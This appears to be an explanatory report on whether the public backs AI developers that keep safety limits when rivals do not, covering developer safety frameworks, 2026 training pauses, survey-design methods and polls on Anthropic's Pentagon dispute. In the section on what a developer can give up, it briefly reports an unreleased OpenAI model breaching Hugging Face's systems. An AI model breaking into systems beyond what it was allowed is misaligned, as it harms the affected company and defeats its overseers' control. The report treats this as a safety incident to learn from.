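# Public attitudes toward AI developers that keep safety limits when rivals do not

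## When one AI developer holds back and its rivals do not

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, and each decides largely for itself how much safety work to do before it trains or releases the next one. The work takes money and time, so a developer that does more of it than its competitors may fall behind them. Unilateral restraint means accepting that risk and keeping a costly safety practice that rivals have not adopted. Matching means adjusting the developer's own practice, up or down, to what its rivals do. Public opinion researchers study which of these people want, and whether those who approve of restraint still approve once they learn that no other developer is holding back.

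### What a developer can give up

Safeguards on a released model are the mildest form of restraint, since customers can still buy the product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Safeguards can require a lot of engineering and computing power from the developer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of new monitoring at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at about 20%.

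When a developer forbids some uses of its AI, buyers who want those uses go to a rival. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was over limits of this kind.

Delaying or withholding a release keeps a new model off the market, but the developer's own staff may still use it, so the delay does not prevent harm from internal use. The OpenAI model that breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026 was unreleased, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Withholding that model from sale would not have prevented the breach. A training pause is a stricter limit, because the developer stops work on its next model and its capabilities stay the same while those of its rivals improve.

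Real cases are not always easy to classify. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay that two reports described differently. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. If a survey question asks only about a "pause", respondents have to guess whether it means a pause in training or in release.

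### The case for holding back alone and the case for matching

A developer that keeps its safeguards does less harm itself, whatever its rivals do. Some harms grow with the number of people who use an unsafe model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, gives the examples of bad health advice and helping users attempt suicide. In such cases, a developer's safeguards protect its own users even if a rival's users go unprotected.

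A developer that holds back can also influence its rivals by example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own strategy, and he gives no figures to support it. A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides modest outside support, acknowledging that two of OpenAI's new safety reports parallel Anthropic's policy.

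If a company keeps a safety promise at a visible loss, regulators and competitors also have some reason to believe its next promise, including a promise to slow down if others do the same. They learn little about its credibility from a promise that lapses as soon as a rival speeds up.

The argument for matching rivals is that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on, the world would be no safer, and possibly less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the careful developer could no longer carry out its safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI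 development*.

But every developer can make this argument about its rivals. If they all act on it, the least careful company sets the standard for the industry.

How much influence a company loses by waiting matters a great deal. Amodei concedes that his Race to the Top works best for the leading company, and that a company in the lead accelerates the whole field. So the argument for setting an example, like the argument for matching rivals, gives a developer a reason to stay near the front. A pause of a few weeks may barely affect its position, but during an open-ended pause others could stop paying attention to its example.

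### How developers' own policies treat rivals

OpenAI included a version of the matching argument in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out which safeguards a model needs and when. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, OpenAI defines a "High" capability level, at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" level, at which it opens new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI commits to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient.

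A later section, headed "Marginal risk", contains the exception for rivals. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in an area, on these terms:

1. Another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
2. OpenAI has been able to "rigorously confirm" this.
3. OpenAI judges that lowering its own safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
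4. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
5. OpenAI keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to back up that claim.

The formal exception allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards toward a rival's, provided they stay at least slightly stronger, but does not require it to. OpenAI also takes rivals into account at an earlier, less prominent stage. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the factors it considers include the baseline risk from other companies' models. The listed conditions apply to the formal exception, and OpenAI does not repeat them for this ordinary judgment.

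The April 2025 wording still appears to be in force but may soon change. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing version to classify a new model. A separate compliance document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, supplements the Preparedness Framework.

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a published safety framework in October 2025 and found that at least six of them explicitly or implicitly measured their own risk against competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Google DeepMind wrote that its recommended security levels "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". The practice is unusual outside AI. According to the brief, it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator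 to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Williams and colleagues then examine what a company would need to know to use such a clause soundly. First, it must establish that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which is difficult even for a company's own model. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while still unsure whether the model required them. Second, it must establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker, but companies keep some safeguards confidential and testers cannot infer all of them from a model's behaviour. Third, it must show that lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk roughly unchanged.

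A second unsafe AI model can add danger even when a rival has already released one. For a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon, the second model adds no danger only if he already knows about the first, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that he always knows or can always switch, and they think he would probably gain something from using both. The added risk seems worse for loss of control. If each unsafe model carries an independent 1% chance of a disaster, a second model raises the total risk from 1% to 1.99%, so a developer that released it because "the danger is out there anyway" would nearly double the risk.

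The brief is a conceptual argument that has not been peer reviewed, and it describes no case of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. Williams and colleagues predict that people may lose confidence in AI companies that lower their safeguards, and that a backlash may come more slowly if companies lower them gradually, but they offer no survey evidence for this.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

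Anthropic was known as the developer that would stop on its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The commitment was never quite as firm as its reputation. By October 2024 Anthropic had added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

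Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to carrying out the industry-wide list on its own. One reason for the change was that Anthropic feared falling behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another reason, unrelated to rivals: the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous capability, because doing so would trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause.

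An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the commitment to delay. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently on 8 July 2026 (version 3.4), and its changelog lists no change to the condition about a lead. Under the current text, if Anthropic has built or will imminently build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A "highly capable" model is one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

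Anthropic also commits that if all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, it will meet or exceed their standard, and will delay until it does. If only one competitor introduces a markedly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix does not list the disputed case, in which a capable rival with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in this and other unlisted cases. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause in any circumstances, including when the policy does not require it.

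### Pauses in 2026

On 7 August that year, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, then an unreleased model, until it could meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By 18 August it had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) intended to prepare models for deployment, and was keeping its largest planned such run on hold. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

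OpenAI later described a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind. This account comes from ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, so OpenAI's exact wording may differ. As a remedy, OpenAI proposed shared rules that would require developers to show that adequate safeguards were in place before passing each new threshold.

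In September, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, joint action by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI, and coordination between the United States and China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. The six-week delay followed in November. Nolan reports that Anthropic could extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January, and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from model-building teams to safety and security work.

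Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors are not the public, but the rise does not fit the assumption that restraint always immediately hurts a developer's business.

OpenAI tightened its controls after one of its models broke into another company, though it said the incident was not the only reason. Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as a precaution that no incident had triggered. People who would readily accept a pause after an accident might be less patient with one based on a forecast.

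### A company among companies, a country facing China

Amodei still rejects a full halt to AI development, and one of his reasons is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The rivals he means here are foreign governments rather than the other developers Kaplan was talking about.

The stakes depend on whether one developer holds back or a whole country does. If Anthropic delays a model by six weeks, OpenAI and Google can carry on, so Anthropic's own business bears most of the loss and the position of the United States relative to China may hardly change. If the US government held back every American developer at once, no American company would lose ground to another, and the worry would be about military power and national security. A person can therefore consistently welcome Anthropic's delay and oppose a national one. But to anyone who regards the leading American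 company as the country's entry in the race, a delay by that company is also a national delay, and survey respondents may well think of it that way.

Most polls ask what the country should do rather than what a single company should do. A respondent who says the United States should not slow down while China presses ahead may still want an American company to keep its safeguards after another has dropped them.

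## How surveys can tell conditional from unconditional support

A poll that asks people whether they agree that "AI should slow down" counts conditional and unconditional supporters together, because it doesn't specify who should slow down or what other developers are doing. One respondent may agree because she pictures all developers slowing down together under an agreement, and would change her mind if a rival refused to join. Another may want each company to be careful whatever the rest of the industry does.

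Conditional supporters back restraint only if rivals hold back too, while unconditional supporters back it whether or not rivals do. To tell them apart, a researcher has to specify what rivals do and test whether people's answers change when that behaviour changes. Most standard survey designs do only part of this.

### Questions that describe one situation

A single question about slowing down or pausing AI is inexpensive to ask, and a pollster who repeats it in the same words can track public opinion over the years. The answers can show unease about the speed of AI, but not what people want from one developer whose rivals carry on, because the question doesn't describe that situation.

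A trade-off question attaches a downside to caution. If a pollster asks whether developers should test their models more thoroughly even if progress slows, people who support caution only when it has no downside have a reason to say no. But the slowdown could apply to the whole industry, so a respondent can accept slower progress and still expect rivals to accept it too.

Pollsters can learn a good deal by stating in the question that rivals will not hold back. For example, they could ask, "Should a company keep its safety limits even if other AI companies drop theirs and release their models first?" Every unconditional supporter should say yes, so the share of respondents who say yes is an upper limit on unconditional support. The true share may be lower, because some respondents may think that a careful company matters most when the others are careless, and would let it relax if the whole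 industry behaved well. Pollsters also can't tell which of the respondents who say no would back restraint if rivals joined in and which would never back it.

That wording also combines two objections. Some people may think it unfair for only one company to bear the burden of safety limits, while others just don't want that company to lose. A company with a large lead could keep its limits alone and still stay ahead. To learn which objection matters more, a researcher has to vary the rivals' conduct and the size of the lead separately.

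In a forced choice, respondents pick one of two opposed statements. A pollster might set "a company should keep its safety limits even if its rivals drop theirs" against "a company should relax its limits if it would otherwise fall behind". Many people would agree with each statement separately, and the forced choice shows which they prefer when they can't have both. But it pushes undecided people to choose a side, and it can't record the view of someone who would keep the limits on biological weapons and relax the rest. The result also depends on how attractive the pollster makes each statement, which is hard to judge from a single pair.

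### Comparing random groups

A survey experiment deals with part of this problem. The researcher divides respondents into groups at random, so the groups are alike on average, and gives each group a different version of the text. If only the sentence about rivals differs between versions, any gap in the answers larger than sampling error comes from that sentence.

In an invented example, a researcher tells one random group that a company's rivals have adopted the same safety limit, and 65% of that group want the company to keep it. She tells another random group that the rivals have refused, and 45% want the company to keep it. The 20-point gap shows how much rivals' behaviour changes total support, but not how many people are conditional supporters.

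Each respondent answered only one version of the question, so the researcher can't tell how the same person would have answered the other. The results could mean that 45% of the public are unconditional supporters and the missing 20% are conditional ones. But some people may back restraint only when rivals refuse it, and their answers would offset those of some conditional supporters in the totals.

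Let *u* be the share who back restraint in both cases, *c* the share who back it only if rivals do the same, and *r* the share who back it only if rivals refuse. The experiment gives two equations:

- *u* + *c* = 65%
- *u* + *r* = 45%

The equations have three unknowns and no single solution, but they do set limits. Unconditional supporters can't exceed 45% of the public, because they all belong to the 45% who back restraint when rivals refuse. They can't fall below 10% either, because that 45% and the 65% who back restraint when rivals also show it add up to 110%, so at least a tenth of the public must belong to both groups. Conditional supporters are the rest of the 65%, or between 20% and 55% of the public.

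| Invented example: share of the public who back restraint | If unconditional support is at its lowest | If unconditional support is at its highest |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever rivals do | 10% | 45% |
| Only if rivals hold back too | 55% | 20% |
| Only if rivals refuse | 35% | 0% |
| Never | 0% | 35% |

Both columns fit the invented results exactly, but they describe very different publics. A larger sample would not help tell them apart, because the problem isn't sampling error.

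Asking each person both questions lets a researcher count conditional and unconditional supporters directly. However, people who see both versions can guess what the survey is testing, and some may repeat their first answer to look consistent. A careful researcher therefore randomises the order, so that the first answers form an ordinary survey experiment. She can then check whether people answer a question differently when it comes second.

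A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Respondents choose between two policies shown side by side, usually several times, while a computer draws each policy's features at random. For AI, the features might include the length of a delay, whether other American developers also delay, whether Chinese developers do, and how much business the company loses. Researchers have used the design to study support for international climate agreements. It is useful here because it can separate the effects of a rival company, a rival country, and the size of the loss, which a single question nearly always mixes together.

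Researchers usually report the average results of a conjoint experiment, such as how much more often people choose a policy when it has a given feature. If people choose a policy ten percentage points more often when rivals participate, the cause could be a mild preference among many people or a decisive one among a few. Respondents also have to pick a policy even if they dislike both options, so they may often choose policies with a given feature without finding any of them acceptable. Researchers can separately ask whether respondents would accept each policy, but even then they rarely show one person enough combinations to tell whether that person's support is conditional or unconditional.

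### Asking each person about every case

The strategy method sorts people by whether and how they respond to what others do. The researcher asks each person what they would do in response to every possible action by the others, then compares the answers. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) used this method in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* to introduce what economists now call the contribution table.

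Their participants were 44 undergraduates in Zurich, none of them studying economics, who played in groups of four for real money. Each received 20 tokens and could keep them or put some into a shared project. For every token in the project, all four members earned 0.4 tokens, including those who had put in nothing. If *g* is a contribution, player *i* earned:

earnings of *i* = 20 − *gᵢ* + 0.4 × (*g₁* + *g₂* + *g₃* + *g₄*)

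Each contributed token produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do. Each player earns 20 if everyone keeps everything and 32 if everyone contributes everything. A player who keeps all 20 while the other three contribute all of theirs earns 44, and the others earn 24 each.

The students made two decisions without knowing what anyone else had chosen. First, they chose a single amount to contribute. Then they filled in a table with how much they would give for each whole-number average, from 0 to 20 tokens, that the other three might contribute.

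To make both decisions count, a die throw picked one member of each group to contribute according to her table, while the other three paid their unconditional contributions. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the average was 6, and the fourth member paid whatever she had written in the row for 6. Any row could cost real money, so the students had a reason to fill in all of them honestly. They knew they would play only once, so they could not use generosity to earn goodwill for later rounds.

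Half the students, 22 of the 44, gave more as the others gave more, and Fischbacher and colleagues called them conditional cooperators. Only four matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less than the others did, and 11.9% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average. Thirteen students, or about 30%, were free riders who wrote zero in every row. Six more increased their giving as the others did, up to about half the tokens, and then gave less and less as the others gave more. Of the last three, two had no clear pattern and one offered a single token in every row.

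That single token was the only unconditional contribution in the experiment. Nobody gave a substantial amount regardless of what the others did.

The figure of one half comes from a sample of 44, so it has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, but later work supports the general finding. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and tightened the definitions of the types. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, while unconditional cooperation above a minimal amount was very rare. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the pooled results as a benchmark, gives the shares as 61.3% conditional cooperators and 19.2% free riders.

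Bechtel and Scheve (2017), in *Who Cooperates?*, took the game beyond laboratory students, a narrow group, to representative samples totalling 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Almost half the population followed a conditionally cooperative strategy, and these people were on average richer, younger and more educated than the rest. In the same surveys, they also gave random groups different expectations about how much others would cooperate, and people who expected more cooperation contributed more. Both the random comparison and the full list of answers therefore work in an ordinary national survey, and a pollster interested in AI could use them together.

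The share of people classed as conditional cooperators depends on how researchers define the category. Under the 2001 rule, anyone whose contributions rise reliably with those of the others counts, even if they always give less. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) applied that rule to 265 people in Hungary and classed 80.4% of them as conditional cooperators. Only 42.6% matched the others exactly. A further 13.6% never gave more than the others did, and the study relabelled them conditional free riders. Researchers surveying attitudes toward AI would likewise have to decide how to classify a respondent who wants a company to keep half its safeguards if rivals keep all of theirs.

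These games are also relevant to the invented example, where all the uncertainty came from people who might back restraint only when rivals refuse. In the contribution table, such a person would give a lot when others give little, and less as others give more. *New Categories* found nobody like this in its own sample, and cites earlier experiments that found 2 among 72 participants and 6 among 36. If the pattern is as rare in opinion about AI, the true split would be near 45% unconditional and 20% conditional, though this is a guess from a different setting. The six Zurich students whose gifts shrank once the others had given half show that people do sometimes give less when others are giving a lot.

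There are better reasons not to apply the shares from the games directly to polls. Players decide what to do with their own tokens, whereas survey respondents judge what a company should do with its money. Respondents give up little by asking someone else for unconditional restraint, so unconditional support could be much more common in polls than in the games. It could also be less common, because a token put into the project always benefits the group, while people who accept the argument for matching think restraint by one developer alone may benefit nobody.

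Whether a person cooperates conditionally can also depend on the situation. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* examined games in which one player moves first and the other responds, and found that most responders changed their strategy from game to game. They reciprocated more often when they had less to gain by defecting and when defecting would hurt the first player more. A survey on AI would therefore need to specify the stakes before any question about rivals. The same person might want a company to keep its safety limits for six weeks while rivals do not, but to drop them if keeping them threatened the company's survival.

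### How much wording can move an answer

Two sets of polls in the spring of 2023 produced different results from similar questions. An open letter had just called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems. YouGov, a polling company, asked Americans three versions of a question about a pause and found 58% to 61% in support and 19% to 23% opposed. In April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a similar question to 2,444 US adults online and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed one, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

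Rethink Priorities had deliberately changed the wording to put less pressure on respondents to agree. One of YouGov's versions mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had signed, and briefly explained why others disagreed. Rethink Priorities suggests this more neutral wording may explain the lower support.

This explanation is plausible but uncertain. One of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition, and support there was still 60%. The two organisations also used different samples and did not randomly assign respondents to the different texts, so the comparison is not a survey experiment. In the same survey, Rethink Priorities asked about a federal agency to regulate AI, using wording very close to that of a January 2023 Monmouth University poll. It estimated 70% in favour, while Monmouth had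 found 55%. Since near-identical questions can produce results 15 points apart, the gap of seven to ten points on the pause can't all be attributed to wording.

The two polls also differed on whether AI would do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% expected more good, compared with 9% in Monmouth's earlier poll. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and Rethink Priorities offered more finely graded answers.

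In every version, more people supported the pause than opposed it, so the direction of opinion in 2023 was fairly robust, although the exact level of support was not. None of the versions tested unilateral restraint, because the letter had asked every laboratory to stop. People who supported the pause were supporting one that also applied to rivals.

Weakly held opinions make these problems worse. In 2023, Rethink Priorities warned that the topic was probably new to most respondents, and that pollsters risked collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. People who have never thought about a subject have little to go on except the question itself, so mentioning famous signatories or China can strongly affect their answers. Americans have heard far more about AI since then,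 but they may not have formed a view on what one developer owes its rivals.

Agreement bias is the tendency to say yes to whatever statement the pollster reads out. It inflates support for whichever position the statement favours, whether restraint or matching rivals. Pollsters can avoid this by offering a forced choice between the two positions or by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. If a large share of each half agrees with its statement, that would suggest agreement bias.

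A survey's sponsor can also bias the results. An organisation that campaigns for a pause has a reason to put the danger first and not mention rivals. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to mention China first. Either can get the result it wants by slanting the question, without falsifying the answers. Readers should check the full wording, the order of the questions and any results the sponsor left out of the press release. Agreement between polls whose sponsors want opposite things is stronger evidence than a large majority in one sponsor's poll.

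Finally, survey respondents can accept slower medical research or a lost lead without giving up any money. The Zurich experiment offers only limited evidence that payment doesn't affect answers. Fischbacher and colleagues asked the students afterwards to fill in the table again as a hypothetical exercise, and the results were almost identical, but the students had just answered the same table for money and may have been repeating themselves. The Hungarian respondents in *New Categories*, who never stood to win or lose anything, offered 54% of their endowment on average, against 33.5% in Zurich. Under the 2001 rule, only 6.8% of them were free riders, against about 30% in Zurich. The two groups also differ in country, period and setting, so money may explain only part of the difference, but the contrast is still a reason to expect polls to overstate how much people would put up with.

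### The missing question

There seems to be no published poll of the public with a direct question about whether an AI developer should keep its safety practices if other developers do not. The search for one was limited, though, and could easily have missed such a question in the middle of a long questionnaire.

A pollster could describe one safety practice and what an AI developer gives up by keeping it, name four rivals, and ask whether the developer should keep the practice if none of the rivals has it, if two do, and if all four do. A random half of the sample could answer these questions in reverse order. The answers would show whether each respondent's support depends on rivals and, if so, whether two rivals are enough or all four must have the practice.

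## Polls on a developer that kept its limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US military could use its Claude models, and within days OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Between late February and early April, pollsters ran at least eight surveys about the dispute or the military uses behind it. In this case a single company held back, and its rivals were other American developers. The US government, a customer, pressed Anthropic to give way. The company risked losing a defence contract and, as it turned out, much of its access to the defence market.

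### The dispute

Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work. Its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, head of the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), told his officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the language.

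Officials said that if Anthropic refused, they could cancel its contract, label the company a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to use Claude without its consent. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* reports Amodei's answer on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". He added that two of the threats were contradictory because they treated his company as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He said the dispute was over who decides, and that the Pentagon would not let a company dictate its operations.

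OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI also had contracts to supply models to the military. Employees of OpenAI and Google backed Amodei in an open letter, which said the Pentagon was trying to get both companies to agree to what Anthropic had refused. OpenAI announced its deal on 28 February. Digiday describes OpenAI as taking the contract Anthropic had turned down, but adds that the public was reacting to a visible fight rather than to the details.

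On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation under one law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. That law defines a supply chain risk more broadly and, on the majority's reading, does not require a hostile supplier, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*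 (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, but the California judge's permanent injunction blocks the other designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

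### Whether a company may refuse

The earliest poll came on 25 February, the day after Hegseth set his deadline and the day before Anthropic refused. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67% said technology companies "have a responsibility to set limits" on how their products are used, even when the government wants something else.

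Another question included an argument against company limits. It asked whether AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or be required to give the military full access "to ensure national security". Respondents favored allowing restrictions by 53% to 29%.

The two results measure different things. A person can think a company is entitled to refuse the Pentagon and still think it made the wrong decision. The 67% result concerns what companies ought to do, but the statement is vague and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing with it. The 53% result is harder to dismiss because those respondents had to reject a national security argument, though they endorsed only a company's freedom to say no.

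Morning Consult also asked about punishing Anthropic, which the government had so far only threatened to do. Among people who had heard of the dispute, 50% called penalties government overreach and 35% called them necessary for national security. ITIF's headline results give 47% and 29%, presumably for all adults. Opinion was closer on using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, with 45% against and 35% in favour. Of the full sample, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot.

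After the designation, YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in a poll for *The Economist*, which surveyed 1,563 adult citizens from 6 to 9 March. In that poll, 44% said AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, 25% said the military should be able to use those tools any way it wants, and about three in ten chose neither.

Respondents could choose a middle course in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March. The question supposed that an AI company doesn't want the military to use its software for certain purposes:

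- 42% said the company "should have the right to decide how its technology is used", whatever the military wants.
- 23% said the two should work out a compromise.
- 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology, with or without the company's agreement.

Some of the respondents in ITIF's 53% might also have chosen a compromise if Morning Consult had offered one. Change Research then described the actual dispute and gave a justification for each side. It said that Anthropic's rules were there to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth believed AI companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. Given this description, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Hegseth, and 21% were not sure.

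Of these pollsters, only Data for Progress (2026) is known to have mentioned foreign rivals in its question. It polled 1,251 likely voters from 6 to 8 March and told them that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted access "to maintain military advantage over countries like China and Russia", and that some AI companies objected to weapons that can select and kill people without human approval. Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against warrantless surveillance, commissioned the poll. In its *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), 53% thought the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations, and 66% thought the same about analysing Americans' personal data.

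So a small majority sided with the companies even after hearing about China and Russia. But the poll presented the point about those countries as the Pentagon's claim, which respondents who distrust the Pentagon could discount. The phrase "some AI companies" also suggests several firms taking the same position, and a respondent could have approved of that without approving of one firm taking it alone.

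Robbins (2026), writing for the marketing agency TEAM LEWIS, reports the contrary result. In the agency's March survey of 1,000 US respondents, 48% approved of labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, 24% disapproved and 28% were unsure. Robbins does not give the question's wording, and the label is obscure; in ITIF's survey, 30% were unsure what to think of such designations.

People may have approved for reasons that have little to do with Anthropic's refusal. In the TEAM LEWIS survey, 38% thought that restricting the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's AI would improve military readiness, and only 14% thought it would weaken it. Some respondents may want less AI in the armed forces, which would also make them more likely to favor Anthropic's limits. A majority (61%) wanted private AI companies to have at least a limited say in decisions about military AI, and 24% wanted the government to decide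 alone. Still, the readiness result is a reason for caution about ITIF's finding that more people opposed penalties than supported them.

### The uses themselves

The published results of two further surveys cover surveillance and weapons but not a company's right to refuse. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March. The sponsor was Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president had just joined a call for Congress to investigate the designation. In the poll, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment, and 76% were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance of citizens.

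Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults conducted between 19 and 23 March, found more mixed results. Respondents opposed "the military using AI to select military targets" by 51% to 36%, but split 45% to 44% on the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes".

The wording probably explains much of the gap between that even split and the 76% who expressed concern. Quinnipiac gave a respectable purpose for the surveillance and did not say that Americans would be the people being watched. Anthropic's limit was on mass surveillance of Americans, so the Quinnipiac question doesn't measure opinion on that limit well.

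Wanting a limit also doesn't mean wanting a company to impose it. Someone who insists on human control over lethal force may want Congress to write the rule, and several Change Research respondents said, unprompted, that it should.

### Party

Support for company limits became more partisan as the questions came closer to the administration.

| Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
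| Companies have a responsibility to set limits (ITIF, 25 February) | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| Companies may restrict uses; the alternative was full military access (ITIF, 25 February) | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| Companies may restrict military use; the alternative was use any way the military wants (YouGov, 6–9 March) | 44% | 64% | 24% |
| Sides with Anthropic; the alternative was Hegseth (Change Research, 8–12 March) | 47% | 78% | 14% |

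The gap between the parties is 8 points in the first row and 64 in the last. Republicans in the Change Research poll sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%, although the firm writes that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines". Independents backed Anthropic by 60% to 17%, and voters from military families by 44% to 35%.

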